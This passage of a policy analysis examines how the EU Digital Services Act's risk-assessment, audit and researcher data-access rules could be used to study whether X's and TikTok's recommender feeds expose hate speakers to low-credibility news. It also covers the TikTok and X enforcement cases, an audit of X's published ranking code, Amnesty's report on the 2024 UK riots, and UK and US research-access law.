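Hate speech can be illegal in the EU, whose members must criminalise public incitement to hatred on grounds such as race and religion. Low-credibility news is mostly lawful, and platforms have no general duty to remove it. But Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and these include harm from lawful content. Low-credibility news could fall under any of four headings:

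- *Illegal content* (34(1)(a)) applies only if an article itself breaks the law, for example by inciting violence against Muslims.
- *Fundamental rights* (34(1)(b)) include non-discrimination and media pluralism. A feed that sent hostile rumours about a minority to people already hostile to it could threaten the first, and one that filtered out credible news could threaten the second.
- *Civic discourse, elections and public security* (34(1)(c)) is the most natural heading for unreliable political news.
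- *Public health, minors, gender-based violence and well-being* (34(1)(d)) would cover false medical claims, among other things.

Article 34 requires platforms to consider the design of their recommender systems, and under one of the Act's recitals they should also pay attention to misleading content, even when it is lawful. But a low NewsGuard score wouldn't establish a risk by itself, because it describes a site's practices rather than the effect of its articles. If an audit found that ranking contributed 1.7 points, the auditors would still have to argue that the extra exposure harms civic discourse or the people the articles attack.

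If a platform finds a risk, Article 35 requires it to adopt reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include testing and changing its recommender system.

Article 37 adds a yearly check by independent auditors, whom the platform pays. They must have access to the relevant data, but their task is to judge whether the platform complied with the Act. They could confirm that X had assessed risks to civic discourse without comparing hate speakers' feeds with other people's. Bekavac and Mayer cite a warning by Meßmer and Degeling that risk audits without concrete methods may turn into "audit-washing".

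### Data for researchers

Article 40(3) lets regulators demand an explanation of how a recommender system works. Article 40(12) lets eligible researchers get data that is already public on the platform. Researchers could use public posts and lists of followed accounts to repeat Kim and colleagues' study with better matching, but they could not see anyone's feed.

That would require Article 40(4), which gives vetted researchers access to non-public data for studying systemic risks in the EU. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, publish their results free of charge and show that they can protect the data. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides on the application. For X, TikTok, Meta and Google, that country is Ireland.

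The Commission's detailed rules for this route took effect on 29 October 2025. Their examples of data that researchers may request include individual users' exposure to content, their engagement histories, the data behind personalised recommendations and the results of A/B tests, in which a platform gives randomly chosen users different versions of a feature. A request for the audit of hate speakers could therefore ask for:

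- every post the feed showed to each hate speaker and control user over several weeks, with its position and any link
- everything the followed accounts posted in the same weeks
- each person's likes, replies and clicks before and during that time
- the same records for any users whom the platform had already assigned at random to a different ranking
- a dated list of changes to the ranking system

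The researchers could supply the hate labels themselves by sending the platform a list of public posts that annotators had judged hateful. The platform could then return the records, identified by code numbers, on a secure computer. The data would still be sensitive, since EU law gives special protection to information that reveals political opinions or religion.

A platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend a data request because it does not have the data or because disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets. If it deletes its records of each person's feed after a few weeks, nobody can recover older feeds.

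Data from experiments that platforms have already run could partly make up for the lack of a right to order new ones. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, refers to an internal TikTok review of a control group of about 10 percent of users, from whom the company had withheld features meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Data on a group like this could show how those features affect the amount of low-credibility news users are shown. Withholding such features also raises an ethical problem. One member of the group, a 16-year-old American, died by suicide after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

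None of the feed studies described earlier used Article 40(4), and it is still unclear how easily requests under it succeed. Platforms' record on access to public data is clearer, and it is poor. X was fined partly for obstructing such access, and Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) notes that in October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings on how TikTok handles it. Platforms that resist handing over posts anyone can read will probably resist handing over feed records too.

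### The case against TikTok's feed

Only the Commission can enforce the rules on systemic risk, and it can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *The Commission takes the lead*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff.

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the Act for the "rabbit hole effect" of its "For You" feed. The Commission reasoned in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, and that this can harm people when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. It objected to both TikTok's assessment of the risk and its measures against it.

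According to Martin, investigators reviewed some 20,000 videos, obtained internal documents, and consulted mental health professionals and system design specialists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. They concluded that TikTok's methods for diversifying the feed were ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

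TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see, as Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. TikTok can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission decides. Outsiders can't check the tests in the same way, because officials kept the methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them.

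The case is a useful precedent for an audit of low-credibility news because the Commission treats the repetition of lawful content as a possible breach, and because an official told Martin that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". But the Commission argues that a long run of sad videos harms the viewer, whereas the main worry about hostile news is what its readers may think of or do to other people. So far there is little direct evidence that a lack of credible news makes anyone post more hate.

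The proposed remedy might not work for hate speakers either. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences and to stop using viewing time. That could help someone who lingers on distressing videos they would rather not see, but not a hate speaker who wants hostile posts.

Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined TikTok's 2025 risk report and found that the report's evidence did not match the risk. TikTok rated the risks of online engagement as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them, based partly on the number of rule-breaking videos it had removed. But its main safeguard against repetition acts on videos that don't break the rules, so that number can't show whether the safeguard works. A platform could make the same mistake with news by counting deleted hate posts as evidence about lawful articles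 from low-credibility sources.

### The cases against X

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025. EU Reporter calls this the first non-compliance decision under the Act. The fine was for misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate advertising archive and a failure to give researchers access to public data. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, researchers could no longer collect the data independently, and X's own application process was full of obstacles.

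On 16 July 2026, the European Commission accepted X's plan to correct the problems with advertising and research data. X promises to screen researchers' applications faster, provide public data free of charge and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping it (collecting it automatically from web pages) (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has until mid-January 2027 to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit of them. The board of national regulators had considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit, and the Commission then clarified several points that X must take into account.

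If X keeps these promises, researchers will find it easier to measure posts from the accounts a user follows, but the plan does not give them records of ranked feeds.

A separate part of the proceedings concerns ranking. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X's recommender system and opened a new one into Grok, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). EUbusiness adds that the extension covers X's switch to a recommender based on Grok. The Grok investigation also concerns other features, especially the tool that let people create sexualised images of real people.

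Officials told Martin in November that the TikTok findings were the first by EU regulators to directly challenge a major platform's engagement-based recommender, so the Commission had evidently made no such finding against X by then. The Grok case was still open on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) published *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, although X had built it into the platform. Self-assessment can't reveal much about a ranking system if the company can leave parts of it out.

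### What X's published code leaves out

Bekavac and Mayer tested how far an outsider could audit X's ranking system from its published code alone. They studied the repository as it stood after its 2025 update, when it held about 615,000 lines, not the system that X published in January 2026.

They worked backwards from the finished "For You" feed:

1. They used X's public statements to list the components worth inspecting, such as Grok and the checkmarks.
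2. They found the code that assembles the feed and followed its connections to each component.
3. They set aside any code that the current feed never runs.
4. They traced each remaining component's inputs until they reached either a definition in the repository or something X had not published.
5. They put each component into one of four classes and recorded every missing piece.

| Class | What an outsider can see | Example | Missing pieces |
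|---|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its settings | The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours | 0 |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the settings in use | The reduction for posts by unfollowed accounts | 3 |
| III. Interface only | That the system calls a component, but not how the component works | Grok's labels for posts | 6 |
| IV. Opaque | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds | 4 |

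The 13 missing pieces include the main ranking model, an alternative model, the services that calculate how well a post fits a user's interests, and the settings for an account's reputation score. Three concern Grok: its prompts and model, the definitions of its labels, and what its topic categories are. Three more concern evergreen posts, evergreen videos and the product behind a video carousel. The last three are the source of some verification flags, the values of 30 ranking weights, and the switches that determine which components run.

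Step 3 prevented a serious error. The repository still contained old code with 36 references to undefined settings, which would otherwise have looked like further gaps in the current system. A less careful reader could accuse X of using a mechanism it had abandoned.

Several of the gaps would matter in an audit of hate speakers' feeds. The code contains a safety label called "UntrustedUrl", which might apply to low-credibility sites, but X did not publish what triggers it. The name is weak evidence of what the label covers. Bekavac and Mayer point to files from Meta's AI agent Muse in which a "safety blocklist" of web addresses included the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press, so a filter described as a safety measure could remove credible news.

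The code also shows that Grok can label posts as left, right or neutral, and that X can log how many of each it served to each user. The logging is off by default, and nothing in the published code uses these labels for ranking. If X has turned it on, the company has a record of the political mix in individual feeds, similar to the credibility record that auditors would want. Vetted researchers could ask whether such logs exist.

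Bekavac and Mayer suggest that platforms publish the settings in use, descriptions of their language models' prompts and accuracy, and a list of the code that actually runs. X has since released weights for its newer system, which may have closed some of the 13 gaps and opened others. Even complete code would not show what hate speakers receive, so feed records are more useful for this question, though code can help explain differences found in those records.

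### Amnesty's account of the 2024 riots

Amnesty International's *UK* (2025), a technical report on X and the riots of 2024, shows how much can be argued from published code. After a 17-year-old murdered three girls in Southport, England, on 29 July 2024, posts on X and elsewhere falsely described the killer as a Muslim asylum seeker. Rioters attacked mosques and buildings housing asylum seekers.

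Amnesty examined X's published code, found that it rewards posts likely to provoke reactions, and noted how widely the false claims had spread. It concluded that X's design was central to spreading the narratives behind the violence. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had reported that social media posts appeared to have contributed to the disorder, and that accounts with more than 100,000 followers had spread the false claims.

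The conclusion about ranking is an inference, because Amnesty did not compare ranked feeds with chronological ones, and an account with 100,000 followers can reach many people without help from ranking. The code that X had published before the riots dated from 2023, so the system may have changed by the following summer. Engagement ranking could well have spread the rumours further, but the code and the posts' reach can't show how much further, or whether people who already posted hate received more of them.

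Amnesty wrote to X on 18 July 2025, alleging that the company had not assessed the human rights effects of its policy changes, such as restoring banned accounts. X did not reply.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

Researchers could not use Article 40 to study what British users saw during the riots, because it covers risks in the EU. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom demand information from platforms and require them to demonstrate their algorithms. But the Act deals mainly with illegal content and the protection of children, so it largely excludes lawful low-credibility news for adults. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to create a right of access for independent online safety researchers, but researchers gain no access under it until ministers make regulations.

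British and EU users can also request their personal data and donate it to researchers. TikTok's export, for example, includes a list of videos the user has watched. This could provide a history of exposure without a browser extension, though researchers would still have to recruit hate speakers.

The United States has no general federal law that gives researchers access to platform data. Senators proposed one in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, but the 2023 version lapsed when that Congress ended. American researchers therefore depend on volunteers, audit accounts or a platform's cooperation, and they can be sued for collecting public posts. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over research that involved scraping. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, but a small research group may not be able to afford even a successful defence.

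The First Amendment may also limit what Congress could require. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform exercises free speech when it selects posts according to its own standards. The Court left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, which is roughly how engagement ranking works.

American policy could also affect access in Europe. Vergnolle writes that the US administration is putting intense pressure on European regulators to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the law that gives researchers their best route to feed records.
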